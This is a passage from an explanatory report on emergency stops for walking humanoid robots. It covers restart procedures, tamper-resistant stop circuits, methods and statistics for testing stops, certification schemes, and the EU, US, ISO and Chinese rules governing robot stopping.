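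Resetting an emergency stop must not start the robot moving. This rule protects anyone trapped underneath and the person releasing a button on the robot's body, who is within arm's length. However, the robot may still have its old task. The University of Hertfordshire warns that its robot's navigation goal might still be set, in which case the robot immediately tries to reach it. A home robot should discard its old task after an emergency stop and wait for a new one.

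Several manufacturers require users to do more than release the emergency button before the robot restarts. SoftBank's cleaning robot resumes only after the user releases the button and then presses start. MiR's *Control panel* describes a separate Restart button, which blinks blue while the robot waits. For the RBQ, Rainbow Robotics tells users to move all people and animals at least 2 m away, release the button, put the robot back in its starting pose on a flat surface, reinitialise it and check the indicators.

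A person standing two metres away is just beyond the 1.7 m that the example robot can reach in a fall, but too far away to press a restart button on its body. The final restart command should therefore come from a handheld control, used by someone who can see the whole robot and the floor around it. An owner at the office or a remote operator with only the robot's cameras should not be able to send that command.

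Rescuers may need to move the robot before anyone restarts it. Rainbow Robotics warns against forcing the RBQ's joints while they are in High Damping. The G1's zero-torque mode lets people move its limbs freely, but its weight still rests on anyone underneath. UBTECH prohibits a single person from moving its humanoid by hand. Someone who lives alone may benefit more from a robot light enough to push away than from any restart procedure.

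### When someone has tampered with the robot

An intruder who controls a robot's main computer could make the robot move dangerously and block attempts to stop it. In 2025, security researchers disclosed a vulnerability in several Unitree robots that could give an attacker control of the robot's computer. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, describes a demonstration presented at the IROS 2026 robotics conference in which a robot that researchers had tampered with attacked a mock human hand with a knife. The robot's main program had looked normal in security checks. Koetsier reports no real attack of this kind. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* found fewer studies of cybersecurity than of physical safety.

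An attack on the robot's main computer may disable the app, spoken commands, the remote operator's stop and the fleet-wide stop all at once, because they usually act through that computer. A button wired to a separate safety controller would still work, as would a wireless stop whose receiver connects directly to that controller and accepts signals only from its own transmitter.

The Unitree manuals do not make clear whether the robots' emergency stops are independent in this way. On the G1, pressing L2 and B is also an ordinary step in starting the robot. The University of Melbourne's *Operation basics* gives the same combination for a robot dog, and a damping command in the app does the same thing. This suggests that the combination sends an ordinary software command, which might not work if someone has taken over the computer that receives it.

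Buyers should ask which control still stops the robot when the main computer does not respond to any command. Changing the default login, as the R1 manual advises, makes an attack less likely, but the emergency stop has to work even if the owner never changes it.

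## Testing that the stop works

A tester can crash the robot's main computer and press the stop button to find out, in a few minutes, whether the button depends on that computer. Measuring how often the robot stays upright after a stop takes much longer, because the result varies with its stride, its load and the floor.

The testers first have to define a successful stop. For the example robot, a reasonable definition is that it stands still within 1.5 s of any stop command and, after an emergency stop, kneels within 6 s, all without falling, hitting anything or dropping its load. They should also record the longest stopping time, since the robot has to stay far enough from people to allow for it.

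### Breaking one part at a time

Component tests come first because the robot can stay still for most of them. The testers jam one of the button's two switches, let current bypass both, freeze the main computer, hold back safety messages until the watchdog timers expire, and disable one of the torque-blocking circuits. After each fault, they compare the robot's response with the one its designers specified. A few trials per fault are usually enough because a sound circuit responds the same way every time.

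Some faults matter only while the robot is walking, such as a tilt sensor that freezes in mid-stride. In tests of these faults, the robot walks under a gantry, attached to a line that catches it if it falls. The line has to hang slack, because a taut one would hold up a robot that was about to fall.

Testing every combination of faults is impractical, since even 20 kinds of fault make 190 pairs. It makes sense to start with pairs that share a cause. A hard fall, for example, could damage both the battery connector and the radio antenna.

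### Stops at random moments of each task

Next, the testers trigger stops while the robot does its ordinary work. A computer should choose when to trigger each stop, because a person may unconsciously wait until the robot looks steady.

Random timing can still miss a short period of danger. Suppose a carrying task lasts 20 s, and a stop fails half the time if it is triggered during the 0.2 s when the robot lifts the tote off the shelf. Then 0.5% of randomly timed stops fail, and a series of 300 has a 22% chance of including no failures. Thirty extra stops aimed at the lift would almost certainly reveal the problem. The testers should report the extra stops separately so they don't distort the overall failure rate.

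In real use, protective stops also cluster around the moments when the robot hands something over or picks something up, because people tend to be close to it then. If one real stop in ten came during the lift, the failure rate would be 5%, ten times the rate with random timing.

### Pushes, slopes and loads

In September 2025, Prather and Keller found no published standard test methods specifically for humanoids, although a subcommittee of the standards body ASTM was working on tests for legged robots. ASTM already had more than 20 test methods for emergency-response robots, and testers regularly use them on four-legged machines. The study group proposed six kinds of stability test for a humanoid that picks up, moves and puts down loads in a factory. None of the six includes a stop command, but testers could add one to each.

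| Proposed test | What the testers measure | A stop to add |
|---|---|---|
| Standing on flat, sloping and uneven surfaces under pushes and pulls | Largest push withstood, sway, recovery time | Push the robot just after it has stopped |
| Walking over the same kinds of surface and around obstacles | Speed, variation between steps, stumbles, falls | Stop it at random points in its stride |
| Carrying loads of different sizes and weights | Largest load, stability margin, falls | Stop it with the load high, low and off to one side |
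| Picking up, placing and assembling objects | Accuracy, time taken, stability margin | Stop it as the hand closes or opens |
| Recovering from a fall or a deliberate loss of balance | Success rate, recovery time, impact force, final posture | Press the emergency stop during the recovery |
| Handing over an object or guiding a person | Contact force, stability margin, the person's comfort | Stop it during a handover to a dummy |

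Testers should push the robot from every side. A push of 100 newtons for 0.2 s changes the example robot's speed by 0.3 m/s, which moves its capture point by about 9 cm. If the robot is standing still, a push from behind keeps the capture point within the 15 cm between ankle and toe, and the robot doesn't have to step. The same push from the front moves the capture point past the heel, which is only 6 cm behind the ankle, so the robot has to step backwards.

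Testing every combination of six tasks, five floors, four loads and eight push directions would take 9,600 trials, ten for each of the 960 combinations. About 50 well-chosen trials could cover every pair of conditions at least once, but they would miss most combinations of three, such as a wet floor, a heavy tote and a push from behind. Prather and Keller also point out that nobody has shown that success in set tests predicts a humanoid's success at real work.

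Testers learn more from a limited number of trials if they measure how close each stop came to failing. Three hundred successful stops are much more reassuring if the capture point never came within 5 cm of the edge of the foot than if it repeatedly came within 5 mm.

Prather and Keller would set different pass marks for different uses. A robot that works among the public may need better balance than one that only occasionally meets trained staff, though it may not need to handle objects as accurately. Tests for a home robot should include stairs, bath mats and toys on the floor.

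### Lost power and communication

If the watchdog time is 100 ms, testers can interrupt communication for 50, 150 and 500 ms. The shortest gap should have no effect, and the longer ones should trigger a stop. Testers should also break the link while a stop is under way. When the link returns after an emergency stop, the robot must stay still until someone resets it and gives a new command.

Power tests should include a cold, nearly empty battery, which may keep the robot standing but lack the power for a recovery step. The testers then cut the main supply mid-stride. A robot with a reserve supply should finish kneeling. Without one, it will fall, and the testers measure how far its body and any broken parts travel.

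These tests can damage the robot, so there will be few of them. Even if the reserve supply works in ten out of ten trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). The component tests also need repeating after a hard fall, which may have loosened a connector in the stop circuit.

### Why failures per hour describe balance poorly

Prather and Keller prefer to measure a robot's balance by success rates. Engineers can estimate a relay's failure rate by testing many similar relays, but this doesn't work for balance, because it depends on sensing, prediction, planning and control working together on a particular floor.

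A single figure for falls per hour would reflect the site as much as the robot. If a robot makes 20 stops per eight-hour shift on a dry, level floor and 0.05% of them end in a fall, it falls about once every 800 hours. If an identical robot makes 100 stops per shift on a wet ramp and 1% of them end in a fall, it falls about once every 8 hours.

A warehouse manager still needs an hourly figure to compare falls with other dangers on the site, and can get it by multiplying the failure rate per stop by the number of stops per hour. The manufacturer's test report should therefore give the rate per stop for each floor, load and task. The buttons, drives and safety controller still need conventional failure rates.

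### The method from automated driving

Prather and Keller cite ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), as a model for dealing with hazards that arise without a fault. Carmakers use it alongside ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448 covers cases such as a working camera that mistakes a white lorry for the sky.

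Engineers using the method look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which a system's known or suspected weaknesses lead to harm. For the example robot, a wet tile might be one, because the fallback controller relies on the foot gripping. The engineers can change the controller, keep the robot off wet floors, or have it walk slowly enough to stop on them, and then test whether the change worked. They also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a child hanging from the robot's arm.

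The method also sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers test known hazards to check whether the remedies work. They look for unknown hazards by running the system for long periods in varied surroundings and monitoring it after it goes on sale, and they add a test to the plan for each one they find.

This adds a search that fault testing lacks. A robot could pass every component test and still slip on the tile, and checking for broken parts would not have revealed the danger of the Unitree G1's kick at the amusement park. But the method can't show that the search is complete. It is also harder to apply in homes than on roads, because a carmaker can restrict automated driving to motorways, but the maker of a home robot can't easily limit the kinds of kitchen it works in.

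### How many successful stops are enough

If a robot fails a fraction *p* of its stops, and the stops are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a perfect record. After 300 stops without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of stops fail.

The table applies this to the warehouse robot that makes 5,000 protective stops a year (20 in each of 250 shifts). It assumes each trial takes two minutes, including the reset.

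| Stops without a failure | Testing time | Highest plausible failure rate | Falls per year at that rate | Stops needed for the same limit if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 hours | 1% | 50 | About 470 |
| 3,000 | 100 hours | 0.1% | 5 | About 4,700 |
| 15,000 | 500 hours | 0.02% | 1 | About 24,000 |

Even the last row would be a poor result for robots in homes. If 1,000 household robots each stopped ten times a day, a failure rate of 0.02% would mean 730 falls a year.

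The calculation is valid only if the trials resemble real use. Three hundred trials on one dry floor provide no evidence about a wet one. If the testers divide the 300 trials equally among six tasks, each task gets 50, and its failure rate could be as high as 6%.

Testers have to report every series of trials. A robot that fails 1% of its stops has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 300 stops without a failure. If the company repeats the test 14 times without changing anything, the robot has an even chance of passing at least once. But a robot that fails only 0.1% of its stops still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300, so a single failure is a reason to investigate and test more, but not necessarily to reject the robot.

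By the same formula, a person detector would need three million failure-free hours (3 ÷ 10⁻⁶) to show through testing alone that it meets the PL d limit. A stop function would need just as many, and hours in which nobody triggers a stop provide very little evidence of whether it works.

Prather and Keller conclude that trials alone cannot justify general-purpose use. They also want the controller to have validated limits that keep the robot to tasks and conditions it can handle, and a safe state to fall back to when the robot goes outside those tasks and conditions.

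### What component data and simulation can add

Component tests can measure failure rates that are too low to measure in whole-robot trials. A machine that presses a button once a second completes 100,000 presses in 28 hours, and a manufacturer can test many buttons at once. If a tenth of the buttons fail dangerously within those 100,000 presses, the average is roughly one dangerous failure per million presses. At that rate, a button pressed once per shift, 250 times a year, would fail dangerously about once in 4,000 years. Engineers can combine such figures for the button, safety controller and drives to estimate the chance that the stop command gets through, if they allow for causes that could disable several parts together. This estimate does not cover whether the robot stays upright.

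Simulation can test balance, and a computer can run a million simulated stops without damaging anything. Simulation is therefore very good for finding the dangerous 0.2 s in a task and choosing which real trials to run. However, running more simulated trials does not correct a mistake in the simulator. The safety network that Chen and colleagues trained missed far more dangers on a real G1 than in simulation, and PRISM's safety labels also came from a simulator.

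Real trials can check the simulator only to a limited degree. Suppose a robot succeeds in a million simulated stops, and testers repeat 300 of them, chosen at random, on the real robot without a failure. Those 300 trials cannot rule out that the simulator is wrong about up to 1% of stops, and the million simulated successes do not lower that figure on statistics alone. To claim less than 1%, the company needs more real trials or a good physical argument that the simulator's errors are rarer, such as one based on measurements of the grip of every floor on the site.

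### What retraining does to earlier evidence

A software update does not change the wiring, so test results for the button and the torque-blocking circuits remain valid unless the update changes the safety controller or the drives' settings. An update can more easily invalidate the results of balance trials. If the company retrains the fallback controller, the count of successful stops restarts at zero, because the new network may fail where the old one succeeded.

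Retraining only the learned controller leaves the fallback's response to each state unchanged, but the robot may now reach different states. A version that works faster might lean further over the shelf, where stops fail more often. The earlier results for individual states still hold, but testers have to measure the overall success rate again by triggering stops at random moments. Enforcing limits on speed, lean and reach keeps more of the earlier results valid, because the new version cannot leave the range already tested.

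After each update, the team can start by replaying all past failures and comparing the old and new versions in simulation. It should then run real trials wherever the two versions behave differently. It also needs fresh, randomly chosen trials, because reusing the same test set may produce a robot that does well only on that set. A 300-stop test takes 10 hours, which is practical for a monthly update, but a 15,000-stop test takes 500 hours, so a company that relies on one can't sensibly change its fallback controller every month.

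### Who checks the robot in late 2026

Three kinds of outside approval are easy to confuse. An inspection body examines a product or its documents. A certification body confirms that the product meets stated requirements. An accreditation body checks that the inspectors or certifiers are competent, without examining the robot.

ANAB, an American accreditation body, has accredited NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab. According to ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026), this confirms that the lab meets international requirements for competence, consistency and impartiality. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) classes the lab as a "Type C (second party)" body, a category open to organisations that also design or supply what they inspect. NVIDIA fits this category because it checks whether other companies have correctly built NVIDIA computers and software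 into their products.

For the IGX computers used in robots, the June 2025 version of the accreditation's scope lists IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 and specifies that inspectors review documentation against NVIDIA's own safety requirements. It lists ISO 21448 only for DRIVE, NVIDIA's platform for cars. The scope includes no standard for balance or emergency stops, so an accredited inspection does not have to include stopping a walking robot. The accreditation expires on 2 January 2027 unless ANAB renews it.

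NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* states that a "Halos Certified" product has passed a review of its design and documents, and that final certification by an outside agency is separate. According to NVIDIA (2026), six certification companies, including TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, recognise the reviewing lab as part of their own process. After the review, they may not need to reassess the computer, but someone still has to test the whole robot.

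Several humanoids already have safety certificates. Robotics & Automation News reported in September 2025 that TÜV Rheinland had certified the machinery safety of Mornine, a humanoid from the Chinese carmaker Chery's robotics unit, including its mechanical, electrical and functional safety. A year later, TÜV Rheinland gave AGIBOT's A3 Ultra certificates in the same three areas, according to China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026). A functional safety certificate can cover the electronics that carry out a stop without showing how often the robot falls afterwards.

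UL 3300 is a North American standard for robots used in service, communication, information, education and entertainment. In March, UL Solutions (2026) announced its first safety certificate for a robot that works in public, the supermarket shelf scanner Tally. The evaluation, under UL 3300, covered fire, electric shock and safe autonomous movement, according to IMPO's *Safety Group Gives First Certification to Customer-Facing Robot*. In November, 紫牛新闻's *接轨国际规范，启元 Q1、启元T1 获全球首张 UL3300 人形机器人认证* (2026) reported the first UL 3300 certificates for humanoids, the Qiyuan Q1 and T1. The article mentions no tests of stopping or falling.

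Agility's Digit has a narrower approval. A nationally recognised testing laboratory, authorised by the American workplace safety regulator, evaluated it on a customer's production line. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* acknowledges that such evaluations apply to a single site, but also calls Digit a "regulatory-approved asset", which could lead a buyer to think the approval covers other warehouses.

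None of these certificates can show compliance with a published ISO standard written for walking humanoids. A guide summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) examined five planned ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots, none of which had been published. A project at the German university RPTU is developing a certification procedure for humanoids that work directly beside people. It includes modular safety cases, which are structured arguments linking each safety claim to its evidence.

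### What a buyer should ask to see

A demonstration video is weak evidence that a robot is safe. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, notes that a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do in ideal conditions, while its safety depends on what it does in rare and messy situations. A warehouse operator can make the evidence below a condition of the contract. A family lacks that bargaining power, so retailers, insurers and consumer groups would have to ask for the evidence on its behalf.

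- The definition of a successful stop, including the time limit and the final posture.
- The number of stops and failures for each task, floor and load, including every abandoned or repeated series.
- The longest stopping time and distance with a full load, as well as the averages.
- The robot's response when the main computer freezes, the link drops or the power fails in mid-stride.
- The conditions in which the manufacturer knows that the stop may fail, and how the robot avoids them.
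- The share of trials that took place in simulation, and how often real trials gave the same result.
- The full scope of each certificate, including the standard, robot model, software version and site, and whether the inspectors tested the robot or only read its documents.
- The tests that the manufacturer repeats after each kind of update, and whether the buyer can delay an update until the results arrive.
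- Records of falls and near misses at other sites, with the hours worked and the number of stops.
- A live test on the buyer's own floor, with the buyer choosing when to press the button from beyond the robot's reach.

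## Meeting the standards and laws for factories and homes

A manufacturer must meet any stop test the buyer writes into the contract and obey the law wherever it sells the robot. Laws usually set goals, such as stopping without creating new risks, and leave the engineering detail to standards. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. In the European Union, once the European Commission has listed a standard under a law, the authorities presume that a product built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

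### Factory standards

ISO has not yet published a standard for industrial robots that have to balance. The British standards body BSI's notice of a proposal to write one, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, explains why existing standards don't fill the gap. ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, excludes balancing robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving from place to place, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial settings.

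| Standard | Robots it covers | What it requires of a stop | Difficulty for the example robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and the work cells around them | A protective stop and a Category 0 or 1 emergency stop | Does not cover the risks of walking |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Brakes that engage when the power fails, and a stop for people in the path | Locking the joints makes it fall |
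| ANSI R15.08 (American) | Industrial mobile robots, including arms on moving bases | Safe stopping of both the base and the arm | Written mainly with wheeled bases in mind |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Industrial robots that balance, on legs or wheels | Not final | Not yet published |

ISO 13850 also limits emergency stops to Category 0 or 1, both of which end with the power off. A robot that stops beside a toddler and keeps balancing is performing a Category 2 stop, which is allowed as a protective stop but not as an emergency stop. In an emergency stop, the robot therefore has to reach a posture that needs no power, even when kneeling might crush someone's hand under a tote. A standard for balancing robots will have to specify how long they may keep standing before cutting the power.

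That standard is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, which still has to pass a wider vote and usually a final one, so it was unlikely to be published before 2027. It covers robots with any number of legs, wheels and arms, and a planned second part will cover installing them at a site.

Even after ISO publishes the draft standard, it will not cover some workplaces. The draft applies only where the public is excluded or has restricted access, so it would cover a warehouse but not a supermarket. It also excludes robots that a person steers entirely by remote control, and the hazards of freezers, where a humanoid might slip on ice or the cold might weaken its battery.

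In the meantime, a manufacturer can follow ISO 10218 and ISO 13850 for the stop circuits and the truck standard for person detection, but it has to justify the robot's balance through its own risk assessment. Two competent companies could reach different conclusions about how often a robot can be allowed to fall.

### The standard for home robots

For homes, the published standard is still ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), known as ISO 13482. It excludes toys, medical devices and robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. A small dancing humanoid sold as a toy would therefore fall outside it, even if it could kick hard. Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021), in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, identified gaps in this edition and called for a new standard for robots in public places.

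The revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial service robots. In June 2026 it was a final draft awaiting formal approval. At that stage ISO's members can accept or reject the text but can't make technical changes.

Its 2024 draft is much more useful to designers of walking robots than the factory standards are. It has separate clauses on power failure and on instability during travel, while carrying a load and after a collision. Other clauses cover stopping functions, stability control and moving a robot in an emergency, and a binding annex sets performance requirements for safety functions. Humanoids in homes may therefore get a published standard with specific clauses on balance before those in warehouses do.

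Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision falls short. In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), Lee argues that safety at home depends on how the person and the robot affect each other. The robot changes what the person does, which changes what the robot perceives and does next. Lee says the standard has no binding compliance criteria, test methods or enforcement mechanisms for hazards that arise this way.

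Lee's point applies to stop buttons. If an older man presses one and the robot collapses at his feet, he may hesitate for two seconds the next time, and a robot walking at 1 m/s will travel another 2 m in that time. The button and the robot would still pass the same tests, but the stop would be less safe because he has learned that the robot may collapse.

The article's introduction criticizes more broadly the lack of limits and testing methods for human-robot collaboration. That goes too far if it means the revision has no tests for physical hazards. The draft has verification clauses for most of them, and an annex gives an example method for testing braking distance. Enforcement is up to governments, because ISO cannot fine a company or recall a robot.

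Lee is more persuasive about the hazards caused by people's reactions. The draft has clauses on mental stress, autonomous decisions and people's awareness of the robot. Two of the three include verification, but that can mean anything from a measured limit to a check of the manual. Lee also objects that older people, often the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the groups writing the standard. Including them might have raised the question of how a person with a weak grip or poor memory would stop the robot.

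Lee rejects making home robots safe by restricting them to standard rooms and healthy adults, because such a robot would not really be a domestic robot. However, a designer can also limit the robot's speed, weight and reach, which protects whoever is in the room.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006. It is binding law in every member state. Robots that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before that date can stay on sale.

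The regulation requires one or more emergency stop devices. They must work at all times and stop the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". Where necessary, they must also trigger or permit protective movements. This wording suits walking robots. Taking a recovery step and then kneeling is a protective movement, and a stop that drops the robot on someone creates an additional risk.

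There are two exceptions, one for handheld and hand-guided machines and one for machines on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, because it would neither shorten the stopping time nor make the necessary special measures possible. A manufacturer would have a weak case for applying the second exception to a humanoid that falls when someone presses the button, because a stop can still keep the arms from hitting someone, and a fallback controller can usually keep the robot upright.

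Under the chapter on mobile machinery, the whole section on stopping, including the emergency stop, "does not apply to the travelling function". The emergency stop rules therefore clearly cover a humanoid's arms and hands, but its walking comes under separate rules. Those rules require a main stopping device that the driver can use, plus an independent emergency device where safety requires it. An autonomous robot has no driver, so it is unclear whether these two requirements apply to its legs.

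A manufacturer should not treat this as permission to leave out the button. Because the legs and arms share a body, stopping only the arms could upset the robot's balance. Self-propelled machinery must also be able to slow down and stop safely, with or without a driver. The table lists this and other provisions that affect the example robot.

| Subject | Requirement | Consequence for the example robot |
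|---|---|---|
| Stopping while travelling | Safe under every load, speed, floor and slope that the manufacturer allows | A manual that allows wet ramps commits the manufacturer to safe stops on them |
| Loss of power or network | Must not cause a hazardous situation, and nothing the machine holds may fall | It needs reserve power to kneel and a gripper that stays closed |
| Stability | Must not overturn or fall in use, with anchorage if its shape is not stable enough | It cannot be anchored while it walks |
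| Autonomous travel | An enclosed zone, detection of people, domestic animals and obstacles, or both | Detecting only adults is not enough if a child or dog can enter |
| Safety software | A log of the versions uploaded, available for five years | Investigators can find out which version was running when it fell |

No walking robot can meet the stability requirement perfectly. The regulation accepts that some objectives may not be achievable with the state of the art, in which case the manufacturer must come as close as possible. But it also requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards through design before they add protective measures. An inspector could therefore reasonably ask why a robot needs legs if a wheeled base could do the same job, for example on a flat warehouse floor with no stairs to climb.

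A company may show a non-compliant robot at a trade fair if a visible sign says that it does not comply. The company must also take adequate measures to protect people during demonstrations. For a humanoid that kicks or does flips, an obvious measure would be a barrier placed farther away than the robot could fall or broken parts could fly.

### Robots that change their own behaviour

The Machinery Regulation has extra rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with some autonomy. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. If software performs a safety function, the machine must record the data behind its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. The data is kept only to show a national authority that the machine complies,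 so this rule does not entitle an injured family to see it.

A separate rule requires the control system to prevent the machine or its operators from changing settings in any way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning. A robot could therefore learn to fold a shirt from its owner, but not to walk faster than its fallback controller can handle. The limit to a "defined task" may be harder to reconcile with a general-purpose humanoid, because its main selling point is that nobody has to define its tasks in advance.

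An independent body must assess any part of the machine that uses machine learning with self-evolving behaviour to perform a safety function. This could include a learned person detector or a neural network that acts as the fallback controller. A hand-written fallback with a conventional safety controller would not fall under this rule, even if a neural network chooses the robot's ordinary movements.

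The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so a company could argue that a network no longer evolves if its values are frozen before sale. The text on risk assessment gives this reading some support, since it refers to hazards that arise as the machine's behaviour develops over its lifetime. But a detector that misses a crawling child is just as dangerous if its values are frozen, so a cautious manufacturer should have it assessed independently. ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned specification for AI in safety functions, might eventually give assessors criteria for doing this.

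Buyers can also take on a manufacturer's duties. The law treats a digital change as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a hazard that requires new protective measures, including measures to keep the machine stable. If a warehouse retrains its robots to lean further over a shelf, the change could meet this definition and make the warehouse responsible for showing that the modified robots comply.

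### Supervising a robot from a distance

Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines must have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor them remotely. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly, but the function must alert that person to danger, and the machine must not operate while the function is off.

The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must refuse these commands unless its protective devices are working and the supervisor has a view, in person or by a means such as cameras, of where it is moving and working. A supervisor who sees only through the robot's front cameras would probably not meet the visibility condition.

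The regulation's definition of a driver includes someone who guides a machine by remote control, such as a remote worker guiding a humanoid through folding laundry. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, the system detects a safety fault, or no valid signal arrives within a set time. For a walking robot, "immediately" can only sensibly mean starting the fallback controller at once.

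### Home robots may escape these rules

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage electrical products or radio equipment. A humanoid with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, and a company that sells it only for household chores could argue that it is a household appliance, like a robot vacuum cleaner. The regulation does not make clear whether a 66 kg walking robot counts as one. The same model sold to a hotel would be machinery.

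If the exclusion applies, the robot is exempt from the detailed rules on emergency stops and remote supervision. The manufacturer would still have to follow the radio equipment law's general safety requirements and the EU's general rules on consumer products, but neither requires an emergency stop button. A robot among trained warehouse staff could then be subject to more specific stopping rules than one in a house with small children. The Commission could correct this by stating that any humanoid heavy enough to injure someone by falling on them is machinery, wherever people use it.

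### The AI Act's "stop" button

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, and to intervene or interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. This describes what a walking robot needs better than "emergency stop" does, because it includes the state in which the robot ends up.

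For machinery, that requirement no longer applies directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It left Article 14 unchanged but moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The AI Act's detailed high-risk requirements apply to manufacturers of Section B products only through the law for each product.

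The Commission must now write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament and the governments can block but not rewrite. The acts must reflect the relevant AI Act requirements, including those on risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, a year after the AI Act's original date for AI in products.

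The requirement for a physical emergency stop remains in the meantime, since the Machinery Regulation's own rules apply from January 2027. It is still unclear whether the Commission will require a halt in a safe state for a robot's walking as well as its arms. The word "relevant" gives it some freedom to choose. The Commission could easily copy the phrase about a stop button and leave the exemption for travel unchanged, in which case the new rule might add little to what machines already have.

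The Omnibus also clarifies that AI used only for convenience, performance or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by describing the controller that keeps a 66 kg robot upright as a convenience feature, because if the controller failed, the robot could fall on someone.

Connected home robots fall under the radio equipment law. techUK's *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) notes that this law stayed in Section A, where the AI Act still applies directly. But AI in a product is high-risk only if the law also requires an outside body to assess that product. Under the Omnibus, an assessment required only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference, does not count. The AI Act's stop-button requirement may therefore not apply to a home humanoid that is exempt from the Machinery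 Regulation as an appliance.

### Supporters and critics of the change

Supporters say the change ends double regulation. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, explain that manufacturers of machines with high-risk AI would otherwise have had to comply with both laws at once. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, adds in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the whole machine. ERTICO, a transport technology group, calls the new framework "more proportionate and innovation-friendly" in *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

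This makes good engineering sense, because separate assessors could each approve their own part of a humanoid and miss a fall that only the parts combined would cause.

The digital rights network EDRi urged lawmakers to reject the deal. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* argues that machinery law can cover physical safety but was not designed for all the harms AI can cause. An AI system in a machine can set the pace of work, allocate tasks and monitor staff, and companies may present these functions as mere optimisation. EDRi also objects that the delay leaves people without the AI Act's protections for longer.

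The objection about monitoring staff is serious, but it has little to do with whether a robot falls when it stops. The delay matters more for stopping because companies are putting humanoids into warehouses now. Between January 2027 and August 2028, manufacturers will have to meet the general machinery rules without knowing what the additional AI rules will require. Meanwhile, they may rely on AI standards listed under the AI Act, if any are ready.

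According to techUK, talks on how the AI Act should interact with product safety laws collapsed on 28 April 2026, and Parliament had wanted to move every product in Section A. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission for occupational safety and standards, says the machinery amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but warns that the result depends on what the delegated acts contain. It seems right to judge the result by those acts, but that won't be possible until the Commission publishes them.

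### The United States

The United States has no federal workplace safety standard specifically for robots. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. Inspectors can use published standards, such as ANSI R15.08 and the American version of ISO 10218, as evidence that a hazard is recognised, even though these standards are not federal law. Without a published standard for balancing robots, it is harder to prove that an employer should have known how to prevent a particular fall.

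The general rules on machine guards and controlling hazardous energy also apply. Before servicing a machine, workers usually have to lock off its power and make any stored energy safe. Cutting the power to a standing humanoid releases its stored energy, so a technician should seat the robot or hang it from a hoist before locking off the battery.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission does not approve home robots before they go on sale. A company must report to the commission promptly if it learns that a product may have a defect that creates a substantial hazard, and the commission can seek a recall. This system acts mostly after something has gone wrong, and it depends on the company finding out.

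The commission can also set binding rules for a type of product. Its rule for walk-behind lawnmowers requires the blade to stop within three seconds after the user lets go of the control. A similar rule for humanoids could set a maximum stopping time and require the robot to stay upright or reach the floor gently. The commission would first have to consider whether a voluntary standard, such as UL 3300, is already enough.

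Companies should not plan around bills still pending in Congress. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### China

China is moving towards binding standards specifically for humanoids. In August 2026, its industry ministry, MIIT, published a draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The standards would cover subjects including testing, safety, ethics and industrial uses.

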